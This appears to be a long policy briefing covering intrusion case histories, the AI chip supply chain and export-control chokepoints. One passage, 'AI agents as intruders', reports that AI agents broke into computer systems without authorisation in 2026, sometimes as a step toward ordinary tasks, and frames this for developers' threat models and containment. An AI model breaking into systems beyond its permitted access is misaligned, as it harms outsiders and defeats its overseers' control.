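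Andy Greenberg's *Sandworm* (2019) is the book to read on sabotage. It follows a Russian military intelligence unit that cut off electricity in parts of Ukraine in 2015 and 2016 and released NotPetya, a worm meant to destroy data, in 2017. NotPetya first spread through updates to a Ukrainian accounting program, three years before the tampered SolarWinds updates. It reached companies around the world, and a White House estimate put the damage at more than $10 billion. The two cases show that attackers can use a compromised supplier for either espionage or destruction.

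Ben Buchanan's *The Hacker and the State* (2020) is about what governments gain from hacking. Buchanan argues that hacking is a poor way to threaten a rival, who may not notice an operation or may misread it, but works better for quietly changing the situation in a state's favour through espionage, sabotage or disruption. For a governance researcher with time for only one of these books, Buchanan's is probably the best choice, because a threat model has to start with what the adversary wants. *Countdown to Zero Day* is better for following a single operation closely. All four books predate the discovery of the SolarWinds intrusion, so they need to be supplemented with official reports such as GAO's.

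### Why the record cannot give a success rate

The public record includes only operations that someone discovered and disclosed. Suppose attackers make 100 attempts and half succeed. If 10 per cent of the successes and 2 per cent of the failures become public, historians will know of five successes and one failure, an apparent success rate of 83 per cent. If the percentages are reversed, they will know of one success and five failures, an apparent rate of 17 per cent. Nobody knows the real disclosure rates, so researchers cannot work out the true success rate from the public record.

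Some kinds of operation are also more likely to be recorded than others. Sabotage is probably over-represented compared with theft, because a power cut is obvious while a copied file leaves the original in place. Careless thieves are probably over-represented too. Ding advertised his Google experience on stage, and a quieter engineer might never have attracted a tip. Victims often have commercial reasons to keep a theft secret, and prosecutors can only try defendants they can reach.

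Detection times have the same bias. The four main cases here went unnoticed for roughly 19 to 31 months, but all of them were eventually discovered. Operations that are still hidden cannot be included in the average, so known cases probably understate how long intruders typically remain unnoticed.

Stoll's case is rare because he could count failures as well as successes. He watched the intruder try about 450 computers and get into more than 30. That success rate, around 7 per cent, describes only one man in the 1980s.

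Case histories are good evidence that a particular kind of attack is possible, but not of how often it works. A company that has never reported a theft of its model weights may have excellent security, or it may have failed to notice a theft. Tests by an outside team are more informative about success rates because the testers know how many times they tried.

### AI agents as intruders

An AI agent is a model connected to tools, such as a web browser or a program that runs code, so that it can carry out a task in many steps. In 2026, AI agents themselves broke into computer systems without authorisation. This possibility does not appear in the four histories, where the intruders are people, or programs whose programmers fixed their behaviour in advance. The closest precedent is the Morris worm of 1988, which Stoll describes near the end of his book. It disrupted thousands of computers, apparently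 because it spread much faster than the graduate student who wrote it had intended.

A developer's threat model now has to include its own AI agents as possible intruders. Like a dishonest employee, an agent may already have valid access to internal systems, but the usual signs of an insider threat, such as debts, grievances or a secret second job, do not apply, and the prospect of prison does not deter it. It may also have no hostile sponsor, since an agent can break into a system as a step towards completing an ordinary task.

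Isolation and limits on outgoing traffic usually protect the developer's secrets, but with agents they must also protect outsiders from the developer's systems. A containment failure is another negative externality, because those outsiders bear much of the damage. Many copies of an agent can run at once, which makes slow, occasional reviews like those that missed Ding's uploads even less adequate. But a developer can record every command an agent issues on the developer's machines and give it far narrower access than a human colleague would accept.

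## How an AI chip is made and who supplies each step

A processor for an AI data centre often goes through more than 1,000 production steps and crosses borders 70 times or more between its design and its installation in a server rack, according to Khan, Mann and Peterson (2021), in *The Semiconductor Supply Chain*. Their study for CSET estimates how much each segment of the industry adds to the value of finished chips, then divides each segment's sales among countries by where the suppliers have their headquarters.

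Khan and colleagues calculate a country's overall share by multiplying its share of each segment by that segment's weight and adding up the results. In 2019, for example, American firms had 47 per cent of design, which made up 29.8 per cent of the value, so design contributed 14 points to the United States' total of 39 per cent.

| Segment | Share of value | US | Japan | South Korea | Taiwan | Europe | China |
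|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Design software | 1.5% | 96% | 3% | <1% | 0% | 0% | <1% |
| Reusable design blocks | 0.9% | 52% | 0% | 0% | 1% | 43% | 2% |
| Design | 29.8% | 47% | 10% | 19% | 6% | 10% | 5% |
| Wafers | 2.5% | 0% | 56% | 10% | 16% | 14% | 4% |
| Factory tools | 14.9% | 44% | 29% | 2% | <1% | 23% | 1% |
| Fabrication | 38.4% | 33% | 10% | 22% | 19% | 8% | 7% |
| Packaging and test tools | 2.4% | 23% | 44% | 9% | 3% | 6% | 9% |
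| Packaging and testing | 9.6% | 28% | 7% | 13% | 29% | 5% | 14% |

A segment's value is a poor guide to its importance. Design software adds 1.5 per cent of the value, but nobody can design an advanced chip without it. The segments are also broad. Taiwan's 19 per cent share of fabrication covers chips of every kind, including memory, and its position in advanced processors is much stronger than that figure suggests.

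A company's headquarters can also be a misleading guide to who owns it. The table shows no European share of the design software market, although the German company Siemens owns Mentor Graphics, one of the three main suppliers. Most of Europe's share of reusable design blocks belongs to Arm, which is based in Britain but had a Japanese owner.

### Design

Designers first specify what the chip should do, then design its logic as a set of connected components. They turn that design into a physical layout of transistors (tiny electrical switches) and wires, and check that it will work. Engineers could draw layouts by hand until the 1970s, but a chip now has billions of transistors, so they rely on electronic design automation (EDA) software. They also license ready-made design blocks, known as core IP.

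A chip's layout has to suit the manufacturing process of the factory that will make it. TSMC, Samsung and Intel therefore give the leading electronic design automation (EDA) companies early access to confidential details of new processes. A newcomer without that access may be unable to support the latest chips, even if its software is good. The main EDA suppliers are Synopsys and Cadence, both American, and Siemens's Mentor business.

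The leading designers of AI processors are also American. Their purchases of high-bandwidth memory are a rough measure of their relative size. A KB Securities analyst expects Nvidia to account for 38 per cent of world demand in 2027, Google for 37 per cent and AMD for 13 per cent, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Samsung, SK hynix face AI memory doubts despite record profits*. These percentages are not shares of chips sold, because processors differ in how much memory they carry.

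A designer also chooses a process node, a generation of manufacturing technology with a label such as "5 nm". A new node typically has about twice the transistor density of the one before. The number once described a physical dimension but no longer measures any one feature, and companies use it differently. For example, Khan and colleagues considered Intel's 10 nm chips comparable to TSMC's 7 nm chips.

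### Wafers and materials

Manufacturers grow a cylinder of silicon in a furnace, then slice and polish it into thin discs called wafers. Advanced chip factories use wafers 300 millimetres across. The silicon has to be extremely pure and the surface extremely smooth, which takes experience that manufacturers find hard to write down. The main producers are Shin-Etsu and SUMCO of Japan, GlobalWafers of Taiwan, Siltronic of Germany and SK Siltron of South Korea.

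Access to the raw material doesn't give a country the same position. In 2019, China produced 64 per cent of the world's raw silicon but only 4 per cent of its wafers. Its share of mining and primary production was even higher for some materials, such as low-grade gallium, at almost 96 per cent.

The factory also needs gases, acids, polishing liquids and photoresist, a light-sensitive chemical used in printing the circuits. Japanese companies such as JSR and Tokyo Ohka Kogyo held about 90 per cent of the photoresist market. Each photoresist has to match a particular kind of printing machine, so a factory cannot switch to whichever one is available.

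### Lithography

Lithography prints the circuit pattern one layer at a time. A machine called a track coats the wafer with photoresist. A scanner then projects light onto the wafer from a photomask, a plate that carries the pattern for one layer. In the usual process, the light makes parts of the photoresist soluble, and a chemical bath removes them. The remaining photoresist protects the material beneath it during the next step.

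The finest pattern that a scanner can print in one exposure follows from a short formula:

smallest half-pitch = k₁ × wavelength ÷ numerical aperture

In a pattern of equal lines and gaps, the half-pitch is the width of one line. The numerical aperture measures how wide a cone of light the optics can focus. The factor k₁ covers the rest of the process, including the photoresist and mask design. k₁ cannot go below 0.25 for a single exposure of such a pattern, and 0.3 is difficult but practical.

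Deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines of the most advanced type use light with a wavelength of 193 nanometres. They are called immersion scanners because a film of water between the lens and the wafer raises the numerical aperture to 1.35. Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines use a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres and, in the standard model, a numerical aperture of 0.33:

- Immersion DUV: 0.3 × 193 ÷ 1.35 ≈ 43 nm
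- EUV: 0.3 × 13.5 ÷ 0.33 ≈ 12 nm

EUV can therefore print lines about three and a half times finer. But 12 nanometres is still well above the "5" or "3" in the names of the nodes that use EUV.

EUV light is very hard to produce and control. A laser hits droplets of molten tin and turns them into a plasma that emits the light. Air and glass both absorb it, so the scanner works in a vacuum and uses mirrors instead of lenses. Each scanner has about 100,000 parts. The Dutch company ASML is the only commercial supplier of EUV scanners. Its EUV sales in 2019 were $3.1 billion, or 0.7 per cent of the value of the chip market. Immersion DUV scanners come from ASML and Nikon of Japan.

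A factory without EUV can achieve a half-pitch below 43 nanometres by using several exposures. The formula gives the closest line spacing a scanner can print in one exposure, but a factory can make the lines thinner. It prints every second line, etches those lines into the wafer, then uses another mask to print the rest in the gaps. This reduces the half-pitch to about 21 nanometres.

Another method deposits a thin film on both sides of each printed line and then removes the line, leaving two narrow walls. Repeating the process produces four walls for every original line and a half-pitch of about 11 nanometres, slightly finer than a single EUV exposure can print.

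Each extra pass takes time on expensive machines and needs more coating, etching, cleaning and inspection. A misalignment of a few nanometres can ruin the chip. If a factory has to add 30 passes and 99.5 per cent of the chips survive each one, only 86 per cent survive all 30. In 2021, Khan and colleagues treated 7 nm as the limit for immersion DUV and considered EUV necessary for mass production at 5 nm. Given the losses from extra passes, this limit seems to be mostly a matter of cost and yield rather than physics, which matters for Chinese factories that cannot buy EUV machines.

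### Deposition, etching and the foundry

Lithography only marks where material should go or stay. Before lithography, deposition tools add a thin film to the wafer, sometimes one layer of atoms at a time. Afterward, etching tools cut the printed pattern into that film, usually with reactive gases. At other points, ion implanters fire atoms into the silicon to change how it conducts electricity. Polishing machines flatten the surface so that the factory can build another layer. A chip may have dozens of layers, first for the transistors and then for the wires that connect them.

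The hard part is removing or adding exactly the right amount of material across a whole wafer. Gases can etch straight down, which makes narrow, deep shapes possible, while liquids tend to etch sideways as well. Small errors build up from layer to layer, so factories measure and inspect wafers throughout the process.

Applied Materials and Lam Research of the United States and Tokyo Electron of Japan supply much of the deposition and etching equipment. ASM International of the Netherlands is an important supplier of atomic-layer deposition tools. KLA, also of the United States, is the leading supplier of inspection tools. Toolmakers have to work closely with their customers' processes, as the TSMC leak described earlier shows; it concerned etching equipment from Tokyo Electron.

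The foundry uses all these tools to make chips. TSMC had 72.5 per cent of world foundry revenue in the second quarter of 2026, followed by Samsung with 5.9 per cent and China's SMIC with 5.4 per cent, according to TrendForce's *Global Foundry Revenue Approaches US$53.49 Billion in 2Q26* (2026). Khan and colleagues had earlier estimated TSMC's share of foundry production of logic chips, the kind that perform calculations, at 54 per cent.

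Counterpoint Research's *Global Semiconductor Foundry Market Share* puts TSMC's share at 73 per cent for the first quarter of 2026. IDC (2026) expects 44 per cent for the year, but the two figures are not directly comparable because IDC also counts companies that make non-memory chips to their own designs.

All of these shares include simple chips, so they understate TSMC's importance to AI. Processes at 7 nm and below brought in 79 per cent of its wafer revenue in the third quarter, according to Market Business News' *TSMC forecasts another sales jump after profit rises 68.7%*. TechInsights' *McClean Report May 2026* (2026) notes that its rivals Intel and Samsung both had chips labelled 2 nm on the market in early 2026, before TSMC. But a product launch does not show that a company can reliably make large volumes for outside customers.

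### Yield and testing

Yield is the share of chips on a wafer that work. A speck of dust or a tiny break in a wire can spoil a chip, and a large chip is more likely to contain such a defect. If defects fall at random, the average number on each chip is its area multiplied by the defect density. The chance that a chip has none is then:

yield = e^(−area × defect density)

Nvidia's H100 processor is an 814 mm² die, a single chip cut from a wafer. A 300-millimetre wafer has the area of about 87 such dies, but only about 63 fit whole because the edge is round. With 0.1 defects per square centimetre, the yield is e^(−0.814), or 44 per cent, which gives about 28 defect-free dies. With 0.3 defects per square centimetre, the yield is 8.7 per cent, which gives about 5 defect-free dies, less than a fifth as many.

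Manufacturers can sell some dies that have defects, because an AI processor contains many identical calculating units and the maker can switch off a faulty one. The full H100 design has 144 of these units, for example, but the version for the largest servers uses 132. If every die with exactly one defect were saleable, the wafer would give 51 usable dies instead of 28 at the lower defect density, and 19 instead of 5 at the higher one. Actual results would be somewhat lower, since some defects hit parts that the chip cannot work without. Published yields are therefore hard to compare unless it is clear whether they include only perfect dies or all saleable ones.

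Testing machines touch each die on the wafer with fine probes, send in signals and check the outputs. The maker tests again after packaging. Advantest of Japan and Teradyne of the United States lead the market for machines that test complex processors.

These tests are taking longer as chips grow, so each machine can test fewer chips a day. Nvidia's Blackwell processors reportedly take three to four times as long to test as the earlier Hopper generation, and the next generation, Rubin, could take up to seven times as long as Hopper, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC reportedly weighs 20% CoWoS price increase*.

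### High-bandwidth memory

A processor can calculate only as fast as its memory supplies the numbers. To generate one token with a language model, the processor has to read all the weights that are active at that step. If the memory delivers them ten times more slowly than the processor can use them, the processor sits idle most of the time. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) reduces this problem by stacking memory dies and placing the stack beside the processor, with very many connections between the two.

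The dies in the stack are DRAM, the ordinary working memory of computers. Tiny vertical wires run through them to a base die at the bottom, which connects the stack to the processor. The newest generation, HBM4, has 2,048 data connections per stack. Samsung's version runs each connection at 11.7 billion bits a second (박, 2026, *삼성전자, 2Q HBM 점유율 21%→33% '껑충'*), which gives each stack about 3 terabytes a second. The previous generation, HBM3E, has half as many connections and reaches about 1.2 terabytes a second.

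The risk of failure grows with each die in a stack. If each of 12 memory dies has a 99 per cent chance of surviving the process, only 89 per cent of stacks work. Manufacturers test the dies beforehand but can still damage them during thinning, alignment and joining. For HBM4, Samsung used a newer DRAM process than its competitors. The process promised better performance and power efficiency, but Samsung had less experience getting good yields from it.

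Only three companies supply HBM in large quantities. In the second quarter of 2026, SK hynix of South Korea had 50 per cent of HBM revenue, Samsung 33 per cent and Micron of the United States 18 per cent (the total exceeds 100 because of rounding), according to Counterpoint Research's *Global DRAM and HBM Market Share* (2026). A year earlier, SK hynix had 64 per cent and Samsung 15 per cent.

Samsung may have taken the lead since. The investment firm Bernstein estimated third-quarter HBM revenue at $8.7 billion for Samsung and $7.6 billion for SK hynix (권, 2026, *삼성전자, 3분기 HBM 매출서 SK하이닉스 추월 전망…번스타인 분석*). Bernstein inferred these amounts from export statistics for the Korean regions where the companies produce HBM, so they are less certain than the companies' own sales figures would be. Problems with data signals had delayed customers' approval of SK hynix's HBM4, and the company moved some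 production capacity to ordinary DRAM in the meantime.

HBM and ordinary DRAM therefore compete for some of the same factory capacity. The three HBM suppliers also dominate the wider DRAM market. In the third quarter, Samsung had 38 per cent of that market, SK hynix 29, Micron 21 and CXMT of China 9, according to The Korea Times' *Samsung retains top spots in global DRAM market in Q3* (2026). TrendForce's figures for the three leaders are within half a percentage point of these, as reported in 聯合新聞網's *TrendForce：北美CSP追加訂單驅動 第3季DRAM產業營收季增24.5%*.

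High prices have not yet increased the supply of memory by much. 조 reports in *D램 시장 1년 새 5배 성장…삼성전자 1위 수성* that third-quarter DRAM revenue was 369 per cent higher than a year earlier, but the amount of memory shipped rose by only about 4 per cent. Large new factories are not due to start production until 2028.

### Advanced packaging

Packaging used to mean little more than putting a finished chip in a protective case and connecting it to external devices. Khan and colleagues described it as the part of production with the lowest barriers to entry. They also warned that connections between processor and memory were improving more slowly than the chips themselves and were starting to limit performance. For AI chips, that warning has proved a better guide than their point about low barriers to entry.

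TSMC's Chip on Wafer on Substrate (CoWoS) is the most widely used advanced packaging for these chips. TSMC mounts the processor and the HBM stacks side by side on an interposer, a thin layer with far denser wiring than a circuit board could carry. It then attaches the assembly to a larger base called a substrate.

Nvidia's Blackwell combines two large processor dies and eight HBM stacks in one package. It needs two dies partly because a standard scanner can expose only 858 mm² at once, which limits the size of a single die.

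The assembly has to stay flat as it heats and cools, even though its materials expand by different amounts, and thousands of microscopic joints have to connect. A mistake is expensive because it can ruin parts that had already passed their tests. If each of ten components has a 99 per cent chance of surviving packaging, about 10 per cent of assemblies fail, and many good dies and memory stacks are lost with the faulty parts.

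DIGITIMES, a Taiwanese research and news company, forecasts that TSMC will package 85.8 per cent of the high-end AI processors for data centres shipped in 2027, according to 聯合新聞網's *2027年先進封裝晶片由台積電主導 CoWoS 外溢帶動 OSAT 需求增5.5倍*. It expects total shipments of 26 million and demand for 2.165 million CoWoS wafers. That is roughly ten AI processors per packaging wafer, since each interposer has to hold several large parts. The figure is approximate because some of the wafers are for other products, but a thousand packaging wafers still represent a very different number of chips from a thousand processor wafers.

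Estimates of TSMC's packaging capacity vary. IDC reported in March 2026 that the company had raised its target to 125,000 wafers a month. Tom's Hardware cites industry estimates of more than 106,000 a month for 2026 and a target of 227,000 for 2027. *TSMC CoWoS output reportedly to reach at least 200K wafers in 2027* (Chen, 2026) attributes its figure to market chatter. TSMC has not confirmed these numbers, and a rate reached in December would be higher than the average for the year. The exact figures are uncertain, but capacity is set to grow by well over half in a year.

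The expansion had not ended the shortage by autumn. In July, TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, called CoWoS capacity "extremely tight" (Wang, 2026, *TSMC's CoWoS capacity remains 'extremely tight' as OSAT partners ramp expansion*). CoWoS, 3 nm and 2 nm capacity were all still short in September, according to Chen (2026, *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight*). New packaging tools now reportedly take about eight months to arrive, so TSMC can't respond quickly to a sudden rise in orders.

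Customers have some alternatives to TSMC for packaging. ASE of Taiwan and Amkor of the United States are expected to take on packaging for server processors from AMD and Nvidia, which could free capacity at TSMC for AI chips. Intel offers a method called EMIB, in which small silicon bridges inside the substrate replace the large interposer. DIGITIMES expects Amazon to use it for some of its Trainium 3 chips in the first half of 2027. However, a chip designer cannot switch quickly, because the chip's layout and the packaging method have to fit each other.

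### Servers

Khan and colleagues' study ends with the packaged chip, which must still be built into a computer. Assemblers mount the AI processors on circuit boards with ordinary processors, memory, network equipment, power supplies and cooling. They then connect the boards inside a rack and test the whole system. The work is difficult because a modern rack uses a lot of power, often needs liquid cooling, and has thousands of connections that can fail. Taiwanese contract manufacturers, including Hon Hai (also known as Foxconn), Quanta and Wistron, do much of this work, often in factories outside Taiwan.

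AMD's Helios system, for instance, joins 72 AI processors in a single rack. In the earlier example, the developer who needed twenty thousand chips would need 278 racks. Each rack also uses ordinary DRAM. A single central processor in Nvidia's Vera Rubin systems can have 1.5 terabytes of it. The memory shortage can therefore delay a server even after its AI processors are ready.

### Why the scarcest part sets the total

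A finished AI processor needs all of its parts, so the scarcest one determines how many a manufacturer can complete. Suppose that a company wants to build processors with two large dies and eight HBM stacks each, and has the following supplies:

| Supply | Enough for |
|---|---|
| 1,000 processor wafers, with 51 usable dies each | 25,500 finished processors |
| 180,000 HBM stacks | 22,500 |
| 1,800 packaging wafers, with room for 10 assemblies each | 18,000 |

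The company can finish at most 18,000 processors, assuming no losses in packaging. It has 15,000 dies and 36,000 memory stacks left over, so more processor wafers would only add to the unused dies. If it doubles its packaging capacity, output rises by just 25 per cent, to 22,500, because memory then becomes the limit. An estimate of AI chip production based on processor wafers alone can therefore be much too high.

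All three supplies were tight in 2026. TrendForce described TSMC's 5/4 nm and 3 nm capacity as fully booked in the second quarter. 이 reports in *삼성·SK하이닉스, HBM 가격 협상력 확인…AMD "인상분 고객과 나눠 부담"* that Samsung has sold its entire 2027 supply of HBM. An unnamed industry source quoted there said customers wanted more memory even after prices had doubled or tripled, because they could not make their chips without it.

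Packaging may be a tighter constraint for TSMC than advanced wafers, judging by reported price plans. Tom's Hardware describes a possible price rise of up to 20 per cent for CoWoS packaging, compared with 5 to 10 per cent for advanced wafers. The evidence is weak, since TSMC has not confirmed either plan and prices also reflect costs and bargaining power. SK hynix's delay with HBM4 and TSMC's rapid expansion of packaging suggest that the scarcest part can also change within months.

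### Which textbooks to read

*Silicon VLSI Technology* (2000), by James Plummer, Michael Deal and Peter Griffin, covers the physics and chemistry of each fabrication step. Chapter 2 follows a chip through a complete manufacturing process, and chapters 5, 9 and 10 deal with lithography, deposition and etching. Policy readers can skip most of the mathematics of how atoms spread through silicon. The book predates the use of immersion and EUV scanners in mass production, although the formula for half-pitch has not changed. Plummer and Griffin's *Integrated Circuit Fabrication* (2023) is a newer alternative.

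*CMOS VLSI Design* (fourth edition, 2010), by Neil Weste and David Harris, is the book to read on circuit design. Chapter 1 goes from single transistors to a small processor, chapter 14 covers design methods and tools, and chapter 15 covers testing. Those three chapters are enough to understand what EDA software does. The chapters in between are mainly for people who will design circuits.

John Hennessy and David Patterson's *Computer Architecture: A Quantitative Approach* (sixth edition, 2017) explains how the parts of a processor work together. Chapter 1 covers the cost of a die and gives a more elaborate yield formula than the one above. Chapter 4 covers graphics processors, chapter 6 covers data centres, and chapter 7 covers chips built for particular tasks, including Google's AI processors.

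Chapter 2 of *Silicon VLSI Technology* is the best single chapter to read from these books, because knowing the order of the manufacturing steps makes the rest of the supply chain much easier to follow.

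## Why chipmaking is concentrated, and when that gives a state leverage

One company sells EUV scanners, three sell high-bandwidth memory in quantity, and one foundry makes most advanced AI processors. Chipmaking was much easier to enter in the 1960s. Most competitors have since dropped out because factories became more expensive, experienced manufacturers had lower costs, many chip designers stopped owning factories, and toolmakers and their customers took decades to develop the most difficult machines together. This concentration can let a government cut off a rival, but a large market share alone is not enough to do so.

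### The cost of a factory

The economist Kenneth Flamm (2024) gives figures for three dates in his review of Chris Miller's *Chip War*:

| Date | Cost of a leading production line | Producers |
|---|---|---|
| 1965 | about $1 million | 17 in the United States |
| 2001 | $2 billion | roughly 36 worldwide |
| 2024 | about $15 billion | 3 worldwide |

A manufacturer has to recover this cost from the chips it sells. If a $15 billion line stays competitive for five years and processes 50,000 wafers a month, the investment comes to $5,000 per wafer. A rival with an identical line but half the orders has to recover $10,000 per wafer, so it loses money at prices that are profitable for the larger company.

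Rising costs explain only part of the concentration. Between 1965 and 2001, the price of a production line rose 2,000-fold, yet dozens of producers could still afford one, presumably because the market was growing fast enough to fill their factories. From 2001 to 2024, the price rose only 7.5-fold, but more than nine in ten producers stopped making leading-edge chips.

### Learning by volume

A chipmaker's cost per chip also falls as the total number of chips it has ever made rises, which economists call a learning curve. If each doubling of that total cuts the cost by 20 per cent, a company that has made eight times as many chips as its rival is three doublings ahead, so its cost per chip is 0.8³, or 51 per cent, of the rival's. The rival could buy the same machines and still be unable to match the leader's price.

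A new chip industry needs buyers for its first, expensive chips. *Chip Shots*, Goldhammer's review of Miller's book and another of the reviews used here, reports that early integrated circuits cost 50 times as much to make as comparable circuits built from separate components. NASA, which had a vast budget and needed computers for its Moon missions, placed the first big order with the Californian company Fairchild Semiconductor. Fairchild's annual sales rose from $500,000 to $21 million in two years. The American military bought chips for missiles and also subsidised research. Government money therefore paid for much of the practice that later made chips cheap enough for ordinary customers.

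Japanese companies reached high sales volumes by selling to consumers. Sony, for instance, licensed American patents and used the technology in radios and music players. By the 1980s, Japanese chipmakers had overtaken their American competitors in memory chips. The US government treated this as a national security threat. It restricted trade in chips, pressed Japan to open its market, and subsidised SEMATECH, a research consortium of American chip companies.

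The American industry's share of the world market later rose above Japan's again. Flamm notes that most of its growth in the 1990s came from processors and other non-memory chips. He also credits SEMATECH with helping to shorten the interval between generations of manufacturing equipment from three years to two. The contribution of the trade restrictions is less clear. The episode suggests that experience protects a leader in the product it already makes, but much less when demand moves to a different product.

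### Designers without factories

Morris Chang founded TSMC in 1987, with support from Taiwan's government, after a career at the American chipmaker Texas Instruments. Because TSMC made only other companies' designs, it could combine their orders. If ten designers each need 5,000 wafers a month, none can fill the 50,000-wafer factory in the earlier example, but a foundry that serves all ten can.

The foundry model made it easier to start a chip design company, which no longer needed its own factory, but harder to enter manufacturing, because a new foundry had to win customers from one that already had more orders and more experience. Much of that experience is tacit knowledge, which engineers acquire by running the process and cannot easily write down. Smartphones later brought TSMC enormous volumes, including Apple's processors, while Intel passed up the chance to make the iPhone's chip.

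TSMC's success was not inevitable. Chang's model relied on design software and methods that the US government had helped fund in the 1970s and early 1980s. Taiwan also tried to build a memory industry in the 1990s. In the early 2000s its sales were roughly equal to those of Taiwan's foundries, but it later failed.

### The long development of EUV

ASML shipped prototype EUV machines in 2006, but chipmakers did not begin mass production with EUV until about 2019. In 2012, Intel, TSMC and Samsung agreed to buy a combined 23 per cent of ASML and to help pay for its research. ASML needed chipmakers to be involved because an EUV machine is useful only if the photoresist, the masks and the rest of the factory's process work with it. It also needed customers willing to spoil wafers on an immature machine.

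An ASML executive told Miller that the company makes only about 15 per cent of the scanner's parts itself. It buys the rest from several thousand suppliers. The laser alone has 457,329 parts, and the mirrors consist of about a hundred alternating layers of molybdenum and silicon.

A competitor would have to find or replace these suppliers and then persuade a chipmaker to test its machine. Chipmakers that can buy from ASML have little reason to help. But export controls give a new Chinese toolmaker a committed customer, because a Chinese factory that cannot buy ASML's EUV scanners has a strong reason to test a Chinese one.

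### *Chip War* and books to read beside it

About two-thirds of *Chip War*, by the Tufts University historian Chris Miller, is a history of the semiconductor industry, and the rest deals mainly with Taiwan, South Korea, China and American policy. A review in The Chip Letter, a newsletter on chip history, praises the book's accuracy, pace and clear explanations of the technology. It describes the book's viewpoint as that of a US policymaker and says the whole book moves towards the question of what the United States should do about China and Taiwan.

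Flamm praises Miller's *Chip War* as the first book-length history to focus on the national security case for government support of the semiconductor industry, but he is much more critical of its economics. He objects that Miller never considers how learning curves shaped the industry, hardly notices its growing concentration, and gives Europe and South Korea only occasional attention. Miller also ends his account of SEMATECH in 1990, three years into the consortium's more than twenty-year history, and credits the American recovery largely to the memory company Micron, which Flamm finds implausible.

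Flamm's criticism matters most for Miller's explanations of failure. Miller presents the Soviet Union's decision to copy Western chips as one powerful official's mistake, but Flamm notes that individual companies also tried to copy the leaders, typically with poor results. The learning curve explains these results, because by the time a copier has mastered one product, the leader has made many more units of it and moved on to the next.

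Flamm also finds it inconsistent that Miller thinks people overstate how far export controls slowed the Soviet Union, but calls controls on China a potentially "devastatingly powerful weapon". Flamm asks what changed. Miller could have answered, using Flamm's own figures, that only three leading producers are left, so governments have to get far fewer companies to comply than they did even in 2001.

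*Chip War* came out just as the American chip controls of October 2022 began, so it doesn't cover how they worked, and its coverage of AI is brief. In 2023, Huawei released a phone with a 7 nm processor made by the Chinese foundry SMIC. By January 2024, Miller was more cautious, saying that even the best controls could only "throw sand in the gears" of China's efforts. The book is still a good first read on the subject, but Flamm's review is a better source on the economics, and later work is better on the controls.

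Three other books fill some of the gaps. Marc Hijink's *Focus: The ASML Way* (2024) is a Dutch journalist's history of ASML. *Fabless* (2014), by Daniel Nenni and Paul McLellan, who both come from the industry, covers the separation of design from manufacturing. For China, Eva Dou's *House of Huawei* (2025) is the history of one company, so readers will need other sources on the country's foundries and memory makers. A review posted by the think tank CNAS (2025) names it with *Chip War* among important recent books.

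### What makes a chokepoint

A step in a supply chain is a chokepoint if it passes four tests:

1. Few suppliers can do the work.
2. Buyers have no adequate substitute.
3. A new source would take years to build.
4. A government has legal power over the suppliers and is willing to use it.

Market dominance concerns only the first test. In January 2020, the United States imported about three-quarters of its medical masks from China. China then restricted exports, and American shops ran out. But masks are simple to make, and within a year American factories had quadrupled their N95 output. Sanctions specialist Edward Fishman uses this example in *How to Fight an Economic War* (2026) to argue that China dominated the market without controlling a chokepoint.

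Fishman argues that a country needs a near-monopoly to have leverage, often close to 90 per cent of the market. To see why, suppose the target of an embargo normally uses 20 per cent of the world's supply. If the countries imposing the embargo produce 60 per cent, other countries still produce 40 per cent, enough to supply the target twice over. They can sell to the target while their former customers buy from the embargoing countries. If the embargoing countries produce 90 per cent, the others can meet at most half of the target's needs, even if they sell to nobody else.

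A state's leverage depends on how much of the market its government controls, rather than on one company's share. Nvidia has more than 85 per cent of the market for AI chips by Fishman's figure, but its closest competitors, Google and AMD, are also American, so the US government can restrict the alternatives too. However, a government may not want to exploit a monopoly held by one of its companies.

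A government's willingness to restrict trade depends partly on how much the restriction would harm its own economy. The United States buys more than 75 per cent of Canada's exports, yet it exempted most of them from the 25 per cent tariff it introduced in 2025. One economist had estimated that the full tariff would cost about $700 per American household, and it would also have disrupted car factories and raised energy prices.

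### Weaponised interdependence

Political scientists have a theory of how ordinary business connections turn into tools of pressure. Farrell and Newman (2019), in *Weaponised interdependence*, build it from five premises:

1. Money, information and goods cross borders through networks. A network consists of nodes, such as banks or factories, and the ties between them.
2. These networks become unequal. Newcomers prefer nodes that already have many ties, because they offer more contacts, more experience or lower costs. A few nodes grow into hubs.
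3. Hubs are hard to replace in the short to medium term. A user who leaves alone loses access to everyone who stays.
4. Hubs are in particular countries, most often the United States and other rich economies, so those countries' laws apply to them.
5. Some of those countries have the laws and agencies needed to give a hub orders.

A government in this position can collect information that passes through the hub, which Farrell and Newman call the panopticon effect, after a prison design that lets one guard watch every inmate. It can also shut others out of the network, which they call the chokepoint effect. If the hubs lie in several countries, their governments have to cooperate. *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence* (Drezner 2020) defines weaponized interdependence as a condition in which an actor can exploit its place in a network to gain a bargaining advantage.

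SWIFT, a cooperative based in Belgium that carries payment messages between banks, is the clearest example. Founded to provide a quicker replacement for telegrams and telex, it grew from about 500 firms in 22 countries in 1977 to some 11,000 institutions in more than 200 countries by 2016. When the United States and its European allies agree, they can use it to watch payments and to cut countries off. On the internet, the United States can collect information from the companies at the centre, but it lacks domestic legal powers to make them cut off other states. The contrast supports Farrell and Newman's claim that a state needs suitable laws as well as a central position, but they present these two cases only as a test of plausibility.

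Their article mentions supply chains only in passing, and the theory does not fit chips perfectly. SWIFT becomes more useful to its members as more banks join, but an EUV scanner doesn't become more useful because a competitor owns one. Chipmakers depend on ASML because of its experience and its suppliers. A country that wants to replace SWIFT has to persuade thousands of banks to move together, whereas one determined government may be able to provide the money, engineers and time needed to replace a chipmaking machine. Chip chokepoints may therefore be easier to escape than financial ones, even though the engineering is harder.

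### Do chokepoints last?

Jennifer Lind and Michael Mastanduno argue in *Hard Then, Harder Now* (2025) that export controls work best at first, before coalitions weaken and targets adapt. They draw on the history of CoCom, the Cold War committee on exports to the Soviet bloc, but their reasoning also applies to chips.

Some analysts argue that coalitions weaken because the leading state keeps extending controls to goods less related to the original chokepoint. Its allies may feel less threatened by the target than it does and have more trade to lose. China is the largest trading partner of Germany, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. When allies hesitate, the United States can claim authority over their companies' products, but this causes resentment and encourages foreign firms to design products without American parts. In the satellite industry, such restrictions helped reduce American companies'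 share of the world market from 63 to 41 per cent between 1998 and 2005.

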